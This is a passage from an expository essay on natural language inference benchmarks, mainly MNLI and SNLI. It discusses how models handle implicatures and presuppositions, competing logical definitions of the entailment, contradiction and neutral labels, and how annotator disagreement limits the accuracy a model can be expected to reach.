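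To look for implicatures in MNLI itself, three experts first examined 200 development pairs. At least two of them agreed on an implicature in only three pairs, none of which involved "some" and "all". MNLI therefore has almost no examples that directly train a model to handle implicatures.

A version of BERT fine-tuned on MNLI still got almost all the controls right. On the some/all pairs where the keys differ, 55% of its answers matched the pragmatic key, 36% matched the logical key, and 9% matched neither. It was more likely to follow the pragmatic key when "some" was in the premise, and less likely when a sentence contained a negation. Jeretič and colleagues write that BERT "reliably" treats these implicatures as entailments, which seems too strong, because it didn't consistently follow either reading. On several other scales, its answers couldn't show a preference for either reading,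 because it treated "or" and "and", or "good" and "excellent", as synonyms.

IMPPRES also tests presuppositions, the things a speaker takes for granted. "Jo's cat yawned" presupposes that Jo has a cat, and so does the question "Did Jo's cat yawn?" BERT treated many presuppositions as entailments, including those of possessives and of the word "only", and it usually still did when the premise was a question. It almost never accepted presuppositions about number, such as the presupposition in "Both flowers that bloomed died" that exactly two flowers bloomed.

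IMPPRES counts "entailment" as the right answer for the question about Jo's cat. By the standard of Gubelmann and colleagues, it is "neutral", because nothing follows from a question. The disagreement is between two careful studies by people with linguistic training.

The difficulty remains in models newer and larger than BERT. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) reused IMPPRES items to study reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They varied only how much each model reasoned. In 30 of 40 openly available models, more reasoning made the literal reading of "some", "or" or both more common. GPT-5 also shifted toward the literal reading, choosing "not all" 20.6 percentage points less often at high effort than at minimal effort. DeepSeek-V4 shifted in the opposite direction.

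The researchers also interrupted models partway through their reasoning and made them answer immediately. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chose "not all" for 35.8% of items with no reasoning, 52.0% after a little reasoning, and 1.1% after it had finished reasoning. Most of these tests asked what the speaker believed, which isn't quite the NLI question, but the shift also appeared when models had to say whether "not all" followed from the sentence.

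If graded against a single answer key, such a model would seem to gain or lose ability when its user adjusted a setting, even though only its interpretation of one word had changed. Kou and colleagues recommend that evaluations report both a model's accuracy and which reading it chose.

### What neutral covers

Entailment and contradiction each name a relation between two sentences, and neutral covers everything else. MNLI describes neutral both as "neither" and as something that "might be correct" about the situation, and these wordings set different limits. If the premise is about a sleeping dog, a remark about the price of copper fits the first wording but hardly fits the second, because it isn't about the dog.

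Torres-Moreno, Hermosillo-Valadez and Reig-Alamillo (2026), in *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment*, list three kinds of pair that share the label. In the first, the sentences are unrelated. In the second, the hypothesis is more specific than the premise, as when "a blonde woman is walking" follows "a person is walking". In the third, the literal meanings would allow the inference, but something about how people use language blocks it.

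Many neutral hypotheses are plausible guesses, and readers disagree about how to label them. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) discusses a premise in which a speaker thinks a report shows "an inordinately productive and successful year". The hypothesis is that, according to the report, "we need to be productive to have a successful year". Readers who find the link between productivity and success obvious will choose entailment, while those who notice that the speaker never claimed it will choose neutral.

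*No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato, 2023) divides the neutral label differently. A pair is a "true neutral" if a reader finds no strong reason for either entailment or contradiction, and a "conflicting neutral" if there are strong reasons for both. Its example of the second is an SNLI item about two people embracing. If they are face to face, they look in opposite directions, but if one holds the other from behind, they look the same way. The annotators split over this item, so it has no gold label in SNLI and people leave it out when they train models.

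To test their division, the researchers trained five models on SNLI and MNLI with four labels instead of three. In one version, the fourth label was "disagreement" and covered every pair that annotators had disagreed on. In the others, they divided one of the usual labels, such as neutral, into pairs with high and low agreement. The models consistently did worst with the general "disagreement" label.

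This is weaker support than it appears, because dividing entailment or contradiction also worked better than the "disagreement" label, so the result doesn't single out neutral as the one that needs dividing. Nobody had asked the annotators for their reasons, so the researchers inferred the type of neutral from the votes, but a split vote can also come from carelessness.

Nighojkar and colleagues' analysis of another dataset, UNLI, is more persuasive. UNLI's annotators had rated SNLI pairs on a slider from "impossible" to "very likely". Ratings for entailments were mostly near the top and ratings for contradictions mostly near the bottom, but ratings for neutral pairs covered the whole range. One premise describes a singer in a leather jacket performing on a stage, and the hypothesis that the singer is on *American Idol* got 0.01 out of 1. Another describes a small boy in a paddling pool,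 and the hypothesis that he is cooling off during the summer got 0.89. In SNLI, both pairs had received four votes for neutral and one for contradiction. Nighojkar and colleagues suspect that some annotators didn't know where on the slider a neutral pair belonged. That may be so, but summer is a much better guess than a particular television show, and the neutral label doesn't record that difference.

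Torres-Moreno and colleagues give some idea of how much the mixture lowers a program's accuracy. They built a simple classifier from 17 measurements, such as how many things in the hypothesis are more specific than anything in the premise. They tested it on SICK, an older dataset of plain descriptive sentences, not MNLI. Its accuracy was 83% with all three labels and 96% after they removed the neutral pairs.

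Some of that gain comes from having only two options. Always guessing the most frequent label would score 57% on the full test set and 66% on the reduced one. The classifier also did best on neutral, possibly because more than half the pairs were neutral. On a measure that combines missed pairs with false alarms, it scored 0.85 for neutral, 0.81 for contradiction and 0.78 for entailment. These figures are consistent with neutral being hard to separate from the other labels, but they don't show that this is because neutral covers different kinds of pairs.

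### Whether readers fill the gaps alike

One reply is that instructions never cover everything and ordinary readers usually fill the gaps in the same way. Williams and colleagues had expected trouble over reference because MNLI's sources are more abstract than SNLI's image captions. They report that it was not a major issue. Individual labels matched the gold label about as often as in SNLI, which they take as a sign that the annotators shared one definition of the task.

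The reply is convincing for MNLI itself. Readers who see two sentences side by side naturally assume that they belong together. All five SNLI annotators chose contradiction for a race car starting up in front of a crowd and a man driving down a lonely road, although nothing in the sentences connects the two. Harder pairs are less clear. Chen and colleagues found unclear reference in about 46% of 500 MNLI items from a collection that other researchers had selected for divided votes. They conclude that unclear reference makes people waver between contradiction and neutral, but the correlations they report suggest the opposite. Even when annotators agree, their agreement doesn't help someone who uses the model on unrelated texts.

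The reply on sentence type also has indirect support. MNLI's telephone conversations have by far the most incomplete premises, yet annotators agreed on their labels nearly as often as they did for the rest of the corpus. The annotators seem to have shared a way of handling fragments, even if a logician would reject it.

The evidence on implied meaning is thinner. In a test described in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition* (2026), people recognised every implicature of this kind. However, so did two language models that hadn't seen what the speaker said, so the right answers must have been easy to guess. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns against relying on "some" and "all" alone, and Jeretič and colleagues note that even this inference varies a great deal with context. MNLI contains too few examples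 to settle the matter.

The reply does not hold for the neutral label. Nighojkar and colleagues point out that neutral is the most common label among pairs that annotators disagree on and the least common among pairs they all agree on.

*From Disagreement to Understanding* treats gaps in guidelines as design flaws that clearer instructions can fix, and distinguishes them from ambiguity in the sentences themselves. Adding a sentence or two to the MNLI instructions would probably settle how to handle reference and questions. A rule about "some" would be just as easy to write, but annotators might find it hard to ignore how they normally understand the word. Clarifying the neutral label would require more labels or a separate question about how likely the hypothesis is.

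## Which logic the three labels follow

Clearer instructions would help with future datasets, but SNLI and MNLI are already labeled. One way to find out what their labels mean is to look for logical rules that connect them. For example, if "The man is asleep" contradicts "The man is running", most people would say that the second sentence also contradicts the first. Whether this always follows depends on the definition of contradiction.

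*Reverse-engineering NLI* (Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) sets out three possible definitions of the labels, works out which rules follow from each, and checks whether a trained model's predictions follow those rules. The paper uses SNLI, and MNLI's collection method was copied from it.

### Three definitions of the labels

Let a be the premise and b the hypothesis. Then ¬b means that b is false, and a ∧ b means that both are true. Eab, Cab and Nab mean that the pair with premise a and hypothesis b is an entailment, a contradiction or neutral, respectively.

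In elementary logic, "if a, then b" is the material conditional, written a → b. It is false only when a is true and b is false. *What If We Simply Swap the Two Text Fragments?* (Wang, Sun and Xing, 2018) defines entailment as a → b, contradiction as a → ¬b, and a neutral pair as one with "no clear relation".

Blanck and colleagues point out that this rules out neutral pairs. A neutral pair is not an entailment, so a → b must be false, which requires a ∧ ¬b. It is also not a contradiction, so a → ¬b must be false, which requires a ∧ b. Then b would be both true and false, which is impossible.

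The material conditional concerns only how things actually are. A dog asleep on a sofa is either old or not old, so with a true premise about the dog, "The dog is old" comes out as an entailment or a contradiction, never as neutral. To call the pair neutral, we need to consider how things could have been.

In modal logic, □ means "in every possible world" and ◇ means "in at least one possible world". The strict conditional, □(a → b), expresses the possible-worlds definition of entailment. A pair can now be neutral, because a ∧ b can be true in one world and a ∧ ¬b in another.

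Blanck and colleagues do not specify which possible worlds to consider, but they suggest including only those similar enough to ours, since annotators may use what they know about the world. If Paris is in France in all of those worlds, "There are Algerians in Paris" strictly entails "There are Algerians in France".

An impossible premise, such as "The dog is asleep and not asleep", entails every hypothesis in the possible-worlds sense. On the strict reading it also contradicts every hypothesis, because there is no world where both are true. The pair therefore passes the tests for both entailment and contradiction.

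The third reading avoids this overlap by requiring, for both labels, that the premise be possible (◇a). Logicians call such a condition existential import, a term from the study of Aristotle's logic, in which "All swans are white" implies that there are swans. A pair with an impossible premise now qualifies for neither label, so it is neutral, and every pair has exactly one label.

| Reading | Entailment (Eab) | Contradiction (Cab) | Neutral (Nab) | If a is impossible |
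|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material conditional | a → b | a → ¬b | never | entailment and contradiction |
| Strict conditional | □(a → b) | □(a → ¬b) | ◇(a ∧ b) and ◇(a ∧ ¬b) | entailment and contradiction |
| Existential import | ◇a and □(a → b) | ◇a and □(a → ¬b) | a is impossible, or ◇(a ∧ b) and ◇(a ∧ ¬b) | neutral |

### Captions of photographs

The case for existential import rests on how the SNLI data were collected. The premises came from Flickr30k, which has about 160,000 captions for some 30,000 photographs. Workers saw a caption without its photograph and wrote three alternative captions. According to the instructions in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, one had to be definitely a true description of the photo, one might be true, and one had to be definitely false.

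In the instructions' example, a worker given "Two dogs are running through a field" could write "There are animals outdoors" as the true caption, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the one that might be true, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as the false one. According to the instructions, the last is false because the dogs can't be running and sitting at the same time.

An accurate caption describes something possible, since somebody photographed the scene. Blanck and colleagues infer that a model trained on SNLI never sees an entailment that holds only because its premise is impossible. They cite Feng and Hunter, who examined 1,000 random pairs from a version of SNLI and found no self-contradictory premise.

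The design also gives a reason to expect contradiction to be symmetric. If no photograph could fit both captions, their order shouldn't matter.

### Rules that connect the labels

Blanck and colleagues call a rule a "meta-inference" if it lets us infer something about the label of one pair from the labels of one or more others. For example, if a pair is labeled contradiction, the same pair with its sentences swapped should be too.

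On the strict reading, this rule always holds. If b is false in every world where a is true, then no world makes both true, so a is false in every world where b is true. With existential import, Cba also requires b, now the premise, to be possible. Suppose a is "The dog is asleep" and b is "The dog is awake and not awake". Then a contradicts b, but the reversed pair is neutral because its premise is impossible. The reversed pair is therefore a contradiction if b is possible and neutral if it isn't, so it can't be an entailment.

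Another rule is that if Eab and Ebc, then Eac, where c is a third sentence. *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge* (Minervini and Riedel, 2018) gives the example of a girl who plays with a red ball. This entails that she plays with a ball, which entails that she plays, so the first sentence entails the last. The rule holds on all three readings. Existential import makes no difference, because the first entailment already guarantees that a is possible.

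Minervini and Riedel consider both rules intrinsic to human reasoning and count every breach as a mistake by the model. Blanck and colleagues object that a breach is a mistake only under some definitions of the labels. If the training data fit a definition under which one sentence can contradict another without the reverse being true, the model may have learned the labels correctly from that data.

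### Testing a model on rearranged pairs

Reversing a contradiction only requires swapping two sentences, but chaining requires a sentence that is the hypothesis of one pair and the premise of another. SNLI has no such pairs, so Blanck and colleagues generated them. They gave three language models SNLI hypotheses as if they were captions, along with ten worked examples and instructions like those for SNLI's workers, and asked for three new captions for each hypothesis, one per label. The main experiment used the output of a version of DeepSeek-R1, because the labels were harder to guess from its sentences than from those of its closest competitor.

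The researchers tested RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT, with an added layer that weights stretches of text by importance. They trained it on SNLI after replacing 75,000 of the original items with generated ones. On the SNLI test set, it scored about 91 out of 100 on a measure that gives the three labels equal weight.

They then rearranged the sentences of the test items into new pairs. The results below include a new pair only if the model had labelled the original pairs correctly. The last two columns give the labels each reading allows.

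| Original labels | New pair | Number | Model: entailment | Model: contradiction | Model: neutral | Strict | Existential import |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cab | b, a | 3,023 | 0.4% | 79.5% | 20.1% | contradiction | contradiction or neutral |
| Eab | b, a | 3,094 | 8.4% | 2.4% | 89.1% | any | entailment or neutral |
| Nab | b, a | 2,800 | 12.8% | 8.7% | 78.5% | entailment or neutral | any |
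| Eab and Ebc | a, c | 2,975 | 96.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% | entailment | entailment |
| Eab and Cbc | c, a | 3,001 | 0.1% | 74.3% | 25.5% | contradiction | contradiction or neutral |

The model almost always chained entailments, but both readings require this, so it doesn't help choose between them. On the 3,023 reversed contradictions, 79.5% of the model's answers fit the strict reading and 99.6% fit existential import. Blanck and colleagues conclude that existential import is more compatible with the model's answers, but say the two readings can't yet be fully separated.

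The researchers' own check of the data suggests that people may chain less reliably than the model. Two of them labelled 100 generated and rearranged items without seeing the expected labels. Twenty of these were chained pairs, including some that combined an entailment with a contradiction. For five of the twenty, the two agreed on a label that neither reading allows. In one pair, the premise describes a man and a woman jumping in the water, and the hypothesis is "They are completely dry". The chain required contradiction, but the researchers chose neutral, presumably because people in mid-jump can still be dry.

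Twenty items is a small sample, and their sentences came from a different language model than those in the main experiment. But the result is what one would expect if annotators accept steps that are only very likely, since small doubts about each step can add up to a large one.

### Whether existential import fits better

Comparing 79.5% with 99.6% is unfair because, for a reversed contradiction, existential import allows two of the three labels and the strict reading allows only one. A model that chose labels at random would fit existential import two thirds of the time and the strict reading one third of the time. A model that answered "neutral" for every reversed contradiction would fit existential import perfectly without recognising any contradictions.

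A more serious problem is that the two readings differ only when the premise is impossible, which for a reversed pair means the original hypothesis must be impossible. One SNLI pair has the premise "A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country" and the hypothesis "The man is sleeping". A sleeping man is possible, so the reversed pair is a contradiction under both readings, and a model that answers "neutral" is wrong under both.

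Existential import could explain the neutral answers only if about 600 of the 3,023 hypotheses described something impossible. That is very unlikely, because workers had to write a caption that was false of one particular photograph, and the easy way to do that is to describe a different ordinary scene.

Blanck and colleagues checked 50 of the neutral answers by hand, and none of the explanations they list is an impossible hypothesis. Reference determinacy was again the problem in 25 of the pairs, where the new premise had a phrase such as "the man" and the new hypothesis had "a man". In the original order, "the man" refers back to "a man", but in the reversed order "a man" can refer to somebody else. "The man is sleeping" and "A man inspects the uniform" could then both be true, so neutral is a sensible answer.

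Among 50 reversed pairs that the model did label as contradictions, only eight had this change of article. Scaling the two samples up to all the reversed contradictions suggests that the model answered "neutral" for about 44% of pairs with the change and 13% of pairs without it, a large gap even though the estimates are rough.

The researchers also judged that seven of the 50 neutral answers came from pairs that could count as neutral in either order. Three had a premise containing "not", and one had a command as its premise. At least 14 remain unexplained, and the most natural explanation is that the model made mistakes.

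Other results suggest the same thing. When Blanck and colleagues trained the same kind of model with items generated by Llama 3.3 instead of DeepSeek-R1, the share of neutral answers to reversed contradictions fell from 22.9% to 15.5%. These figures cover all 3,237 contradictions in the test set, including those the model had first labelled wrongly. The number of impossible hypotheses was the same both times, so it can't explain the change.

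Minervini and Riedel had found even larger differences between three older models. The models changed their label on 10%, 17% and 46% of the SNLI pairs they had labelled as contradictions when the two sentences were swapped. In 24% of cases, the third model also failed to recognise that a sentence entails itself. On the existential-import reading, a sentence fails to entail itself only if it is impossible. SNLI plainly does not contain that many impossible sentences, so these failures are not good evidence of what the labels mean, and neither is the model's inconsistency about contradictions.

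Wang, Sun and Xing compared the errors of five models on swapped pairs. They listed the 400 pairs that each model got wrong most often, and no two lists shared more than seven. If certain hypotheses really made neutral the right answer, different models should have made errors on the same ones. But two random selections of 400 from a test set of 10,000 would share about 16 pairs, so the overlap is strangely small and the result needs some caution.

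Blanck and colleagues argue more broadly that the model usually complied more often with rules that hold under existential import than with rules that hold only on the strict reading. But compliance depended heavily on which label a rule excluded. The model complied at least 99.2% of the time with each of the six rules that exclude only entailment, and between 88.3% and 97.6% of the time with the six that exclude only contradiction. Existential import supports five of the six rules that exclude only entailment, while the strict reading supports three, so existential import has an advantage that has little to do with logic.

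Among the rules that exclude contradiction, the two that hold only under existential import still did about seven percentage points better than the two that hold only on the strict reading. However, the first two start from entailments and the other two from neutral pairs. All four also hold on both readings as long as every sentence is possible.

The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer existential import to the strict conditional. Existential import is a reasonable description of SNLI's premises, but the evidence for this is how the researchers collected the captions, not the model's answers. A better test would give people and models plainly impossible premises, such as a dog that is both asleep and awake, and see which label they choose.

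A defender of the model could reply that people label inconsistently too. *Math Natural Language Inference* (de Paiva, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that consistent human labels were difficult to get even for mathematical texts, and that the mathematicians on the team agreed with one another on 80 of 89 pairs. If human labels are also inconsistent about contradictions, a model may have learned the inconsistency from them.

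In *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019) penalized BERT during training whenever swapping the premise and hypothesis changed the probability it gave to contradiction. This nearly eliminated these inconsistencies without reducing accuracy, which suggests that a model can fit the human labels just as well while treating contradiction as holding in both directions.

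### From SNLI to MNLI

MNLI's instructions closely resemble SNLI's, and the wording Williams and colleagues use for their readers is even closer to the possible-worlds definition. The argument against the material conditional applies fully to MNLI, since it also has a neutral label, which roughly a third of its pairs have.

The argument that every premise is possible is harder to make for MNLI, because its premises don't come from photographs. The prompt describes the line as being about a situation or event, but some lines come from science fiction and fantasy. Whether a premise about a wizard is possible depends on which worlds count, and an annotator would probably accept the world of the story. None of the three readings applies to questions and commands, because they are neither true nor false.

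MNLI also contains much more of the language that complicates such rules. In the development sets, 31% of MNLI pairs contain a negation, compared with 5% of SNLI pairs. Modal verbs such as "might" and "should" appear in 28% of MNLI pairs and fewer than 1% of SNLI pairs, and the word "if" appears in 15% of MNLI pairs and 4% of SNLI pairs. Blanck and colleagues didn't repeat their experiment on MNLI, and the percentages there could easily differ from those they report for SNLI.

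Li and colleagues compared SNLI and MNLI directly by training one copy of BERT on each and testing both on 100,000 pairs of photo captions. Of the pairs that a model labelled as a contradiction in at least one order, the SNLI model gave a different label in the other order 60.3% of the time, and the MNLI model 58.9%. BERT seems to have learned roughly as little from MNLI as from SNLI about keeping the contradiction label when a pair is reversed. The rates are probably so high because Li and colleagues paired the captions at random. Captions of different photographs contradict each other only if the reader assumes that they describe the same scene.

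A more recent test shows how much the choice of sentences and model can matter. In *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) used DeBERTa, a newer model trained on MNLI, to compare different answers to the same question, such as "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century". When DeBERTa labeled a pair a contradiction, it gave the same label with the answers swapped 92.8% of the time. When it found that one answer entailed a second and the second entailed a third, it found that the first entailed the third 97.0% of the time. The shared question makes clear what both answers are about, so uncertainty over reference can cause few failures. DeBERTa is also a stronger model than BERT, and the study can't show how much of the result is due to the model and how much to the sentences.

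The choice between the strict conditional and existential import hardly affects a program's MNLI score. The two readings give the same label to every pair whose premise is possible, and the premises of nearly all of MNLI's ordinary pairs must be possible. The choice of possible worlds matters much more, as with the pair about Algerians in Paris. MNLI's instructions leave that choice to the annotator's sense of what is "definitely correct".

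## Annotator disagreement and the ceiling on accuracy

Annotators disagree about what is "definitely correct", and MNLI's labels are decided by majority vote. Every test item therefore has one right answer, even where the annotators were split. This limits the accuracy we can expect from a model and complicates comparisons between models and people.

### From five labels to one

An MNLI gold label needs at least three of five votes, one from the person who wrote the hypothesis and four from checkers. Williams and colleagues report that all five agreed on 58.2% of pairs. On 1.8%, no label got three votes, and they advised against using these pairs in standard evaluations. This is why GLUE includes only 19,643 of the corpus's 20,000 test items.

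On the remaining 40% of pairs, one or two people chose a label other than the gold label. In the matched half of the development set, the gold label got only three votes on 1,599 of 10,000 pairs.

Individual labels match the gold label 88.7% of the time. This overstates the accuracy of a typical person, because each label helped decide the gold label it is compared with. In a three-to-two vote, for example, three of the five people match the gold label by definition. A sixth person, whose label didn't count toward the vote, would probably match it less often.

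The checkers outvoted the person who wrote the hypothesis on 5.6% of pairs. If the unchecked training pairs resemble the checked ones, about 7% of their labels would not have won a majority vote.

### Fifty or a hundred opinions per pair

Five votes on an example are too few to distinguish an annotator's mistake from real disagreement. A single dissenter may have clicked the wrong button or may hold a view shared by a fifth of all readers.

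Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 100 pairs from each of five inference datasets, including MNLI and one of the RTE sets, and asked 50 people to rate each pair on a slider from definitely not true to definitely true. After they removed unreliable raters and unusable answers, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

If people disagreed only through carelessness, the ratings for a pair should scatter around one true answer. To test this, the researchers set aside ten ratings per pair and fitted two statistical models to the rest, one with a single cluster of ratings and one that allowed several. One cluster was enough for most pairs, but 20% had a second cluster with more than a fifth of the weight. Where the two models differed, the one with several clusters usually predicted the ten unseen ratings better. Random slips would not produce a cluster that reappears among other raters.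 Raters disagreed, for example, over whether swatting something necessarily means hitting it with force.

Annotators disagreed more when they saw more context. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 with single words to 0.41 with sentences and 0.56 with whole paragraphs. Longer texts take more effort to read, which may explain part of the increase.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, studied pairs on which the vote was close. They built a dataset called ChaosNLI by collecting 100 new labels for each of the 1,599 MNLI pairs whose gold label had received three votes, and for each of 1,514 similar pairs from SNLI. Prospective annotators first had to label five easy pairs correctly, and about 40% failed. The researchers then hid more easy pairs among the real ones and blocked anyone whose accuracy on the hidden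 pairs fell below 75%.

The new majority differed from the old gold label on 31.8% of these MNLI pairs, which is 5.1% of the matched development set. In one premise, a man sees "Adrin's hands cocking back a pair of dragon-hammered pistols", and the hypothesis is that he had spotted Adrin preparing to fire. The original annotators voted three to two for neutral, but 94 of the 100 new annotators chose entailment. The new annotators were still divided on other pairs. One premise describes men in a bar and a blonde woman with "a fabulous face and figure". For the hypothesis that the men didn't appreciate her figure, 56 annotators chose contradiction and 44 chose neutral.

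The 31.8% figure applies only to pairs that Nie and colleagues chose because the vote had been close. In a pilot, they also collected 50 labels for each of 100 SNLI pairs whose original five labels all matched. On average, the votes on these pairs were about as mixed as a 94 to 6 split, compared with a 76 to 24 split for the SNLI pairs in ChaosNLI.

### Mistakes and real differences

Some of the disagreement, however, is carelessness. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators assign one or more labels to each of 500 ChaosNLI pairs from MNLI and give a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, the annotators judged all the reasons, including their own, without being told who had written them. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own reason.

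By this standard, 129 of the 878 labels were errors, and 37.6% of the pairs had at least one error. In one pair, the premise says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis says they can cost as much as $5. An annotator chose contradiction and later withdrew that label because the premise gives no upper limit. Two of the other annotators still found the reason for contradiction convincing.

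After the researchers removed the errors, the average number of labels per pair fell from 1.76 to 1.50. A stricter test, which kept a reason only if at least two of the other three annotators accepted it, lowered the average to 1.28. Because that test was a majority vote, it was bound to remove minority readings along with mistakes.

Annotators on both sides of a disagreement also tend to be fairly confident. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, had five annotators label each of 225 SNLI pairs and rate their confidence from 1 to 6. Confidence averaged 5.39 when all five agreed and 4.67 when they split three to two. The same annotators later judged each hypothesis against the photograph that the caption described, which could have resolved ambiguities in the caption. Disagreement fell for 63 pairs but rose for 85.

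### Where disagreements come from

In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe looked for causes of disagreement in the sentences themselves. They examined 450 of the MNLI pairs in ChaosNLI, and 60 more on which the original five annotators had reached no majority. They found ten sources of disagreement, which they sorted into three groups. The counts below are for the 450 pairs, and one pair can have several sources.

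| Group | Source | Pairs | What readers disagree about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence meaning | Likely but unstated conclusions | 165 | Sir James nods after someone says "It's absurd". Does he think it's absurd? |
| | Word meaning | 124 | Are "advances in electronics" covered by a statement about technological advances? |
| | Implicature | 24 | A village sells "some of the most authentic" papyrus. Is it the only place that does? |
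| | Garbled text | 22 | Does "profit rather" say anything about how good the profit was? |
| | Presupposition | 12 | Does "What changed?" rule out "Nothing changed"? |
| Guidelines | Reference | 75 | Do both sentences mean the same prime minister? |
| | Questions as hypotheses | 15 | Can a question follow from anything? |
| | Time | 12 | Does the hypothesis refer to before or after a product's release? |
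| Annotator behaviour | Small additions | 51 | The hypothesis repeats a statistic but adds "said the report". Does that matter? |
| | Many shared words | 8 | Townsfolk make something sound convincing. Do they find it convincing themselves? |

Gaps in the guidelines affect at most 102 of the 450 pairs, so clearer instructions would not resolve most of the disagreement. The categories are partly a matter of judgement. One annotator developed them, and a second, who categorised 110 pairs, agreed with the first reasonably well (0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement).

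Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, found that the presence of words such as "not", "every" and "most" explains only a few percent of the variation in disagreement across ChaosNLI, even though such words make inferences harder to track. The result might differ on a sample that included pairs with clear votes.

Jiang and de Marneffe also point out that similar votes can arise in different ways. Readers of the pair about Sir James may all think he probably agrees, and differ only over whether "probably" is enough for entailment. With the pair about a product's release, readers may each be certain of their answer but be thinking of different moments. The vote count doesn't show which happened.

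### Pairs with more than one right answer

One way to resolve disagreement about what a sentence means is to rewrite it. Liu, Wu and colleagues did this in AmbiEnt, a benchmark of 1,645 sentence pairs presented in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023). About 35% of the pairs have more than one correct label, and each of these has a rewritten version for every label.

Nine crowdworkers labeled the premise "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" with the hypothesis that the cat was not hit. Seven chose neutral and two chose contradiction. All nine chose neutral when the premise began "I'm worried", and contradiction when it began "I'm sorry to share that". Across the ambiguous pairs, agreement measured by Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.12 for the original wording to 0.67 for the rewritten versions.

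The workers also recognised readings other than their own. They accepted 96.7% of the intended interpretations as possible meanings of the sentence, compared with 46.7% of deliberately inexact paraphrases. Much of the disagreement on these pairs therefore came from asking people to choose one label when they could see reasons for two. We can't tell from AmbiEnt how much of MNLI's disagreement arose this way, because the researchers looked for ambiguous sentences and had a language model generate most of the pairs.

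*From Disagreement to Understanding* argues that programs should detect ambiguity before they draw any inference. A program would decide whether a pair is ambiguous, identify the type of ambiguity, write out the possible readings, and label each one. The paper focuses on ambiguity because it is a property of the text, unlike gaps in the guidelines. The proposal is untested, and according to the paper, no dataset labels pairs by type of ambiguity.

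The proposal fits the sentence about the cat well but the pair about Sir James less well, although the paper counts such likely conclusions as ambiguity too. "Sir James nodded" has one clear meaning, but readers disagree about what the nod is evidence for. Rewriting the sentence would not settle that without adding information, and likely conclusions are the most common source in the table above. Recognising ambiguity also takes human judgement. When four of the AmbiEnt researchers independently checked 50 pairs, their agreement on whether neutral was a possible label had a kappa of only 0.44.

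### How disagreement limits accuracy

An invented example shows what split opinions do to a test score. Suppose competent readers divide 60/40 between entailment and neutral on some pair, and a panel of five random readers votes on it. The more popular label wins if three, four or all five of them choose it:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.683

The panel therefore picks the larger side 68% of the time. In the other 32% of cases, the gold label is the minority view. Two separate panels agree if both pick the larger side or both pick the smaller one:

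0.683² + 0.317² ≈ 0.567

They give the same answer only 57% of the time, not much better than two coin tosses.

Now take a test of 100 items, of which 80 are clear to everyone and 20 are split 60/40. The expected scores are:

- 93.7% for a predictor that always knows the majority view (80 + 20 × 0.683)
- 91.3% for a second panel of five people (80 + 20 × 0.567)
- 90.7% for a single reader, who matches the gold label on about 54% of the split items

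The predictor loses 6.3 points, but none of the loss comes from misunderstanding. It scores 2.4 points higher than the second panel, whose members are competent readers, only because it has information about which view is more popular.

The 93.7% figure is an average, so a predictor could exceed it on 100 items by luck. A program could also exceed it regularly if the texts held clues to how the original panel voted. In MNLI, one of the five votes came from the person who wrote the hypothesis to fit a label, so recognising how people write neutral sentences could help a program predict that vote.

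ChaosNLI allows a rough estimate for the real test. Someone who always gave the 100-person majority label would match the old gold label on 68.2% of the close pairs. If they matched it on every other pair, they would score about 95% on the matched development set. That estimate is probably too high, because some gold labels with four votes must also be minority views.

### How people scored on GLUE

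*Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) measured human performance on all nine GLUE tasks. Crowdworkers read short instructions and practised on 20 development items, for which they could reveal the answers. Anyone who scored below 65% could not continue. For most tasks, the researchers then drew 500 random test items, collected labels from five workers for each, and compared the majority label with GLUE's hidden label.

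They reported the results alongside those of BERT, and separately for the items on which all five workers agreed.

| Task | People | BERT | People, unanimous items | BERT, same items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | 92.0 | 86.7 | 98.5 | 96.4 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 92.8 | 85.9 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| QNLI | 91.2 | 92.7 | 95.1 | 93.6 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 70.1 | 97.4 | 73.0 |

Estimated human performance averaged 87.1 across the GLUE tasks, including 95.9 on WNLI. The leading system had passed that average by July 2019.

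For MNLI, the researchers compared one panel of five with another, as in the invented example. Some of the missing 8 points must come from items on which two competent panels would disagree. The human score rises to 98.5 on the matched items where the new panel was unanimous. Those items are also easier, as BERT's higher score on them shows, so the rise doesn't prove that all the other errors were matters of opinion. With only 500 items, an accuracy of 92% also has a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way.

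BERT also trained on about 393,000 MNLI items, while the human workers had 20 examples. From that many items, BERT could learn how MNLI's annotators tended to label doubtful cases. When Nangia and Bowman trained BERT on only 500 items, its accuracy fell to 61.8% on matched MNLI and 85.7% on QNLI. They call their human scores conservative and expect that people would do better with more training.

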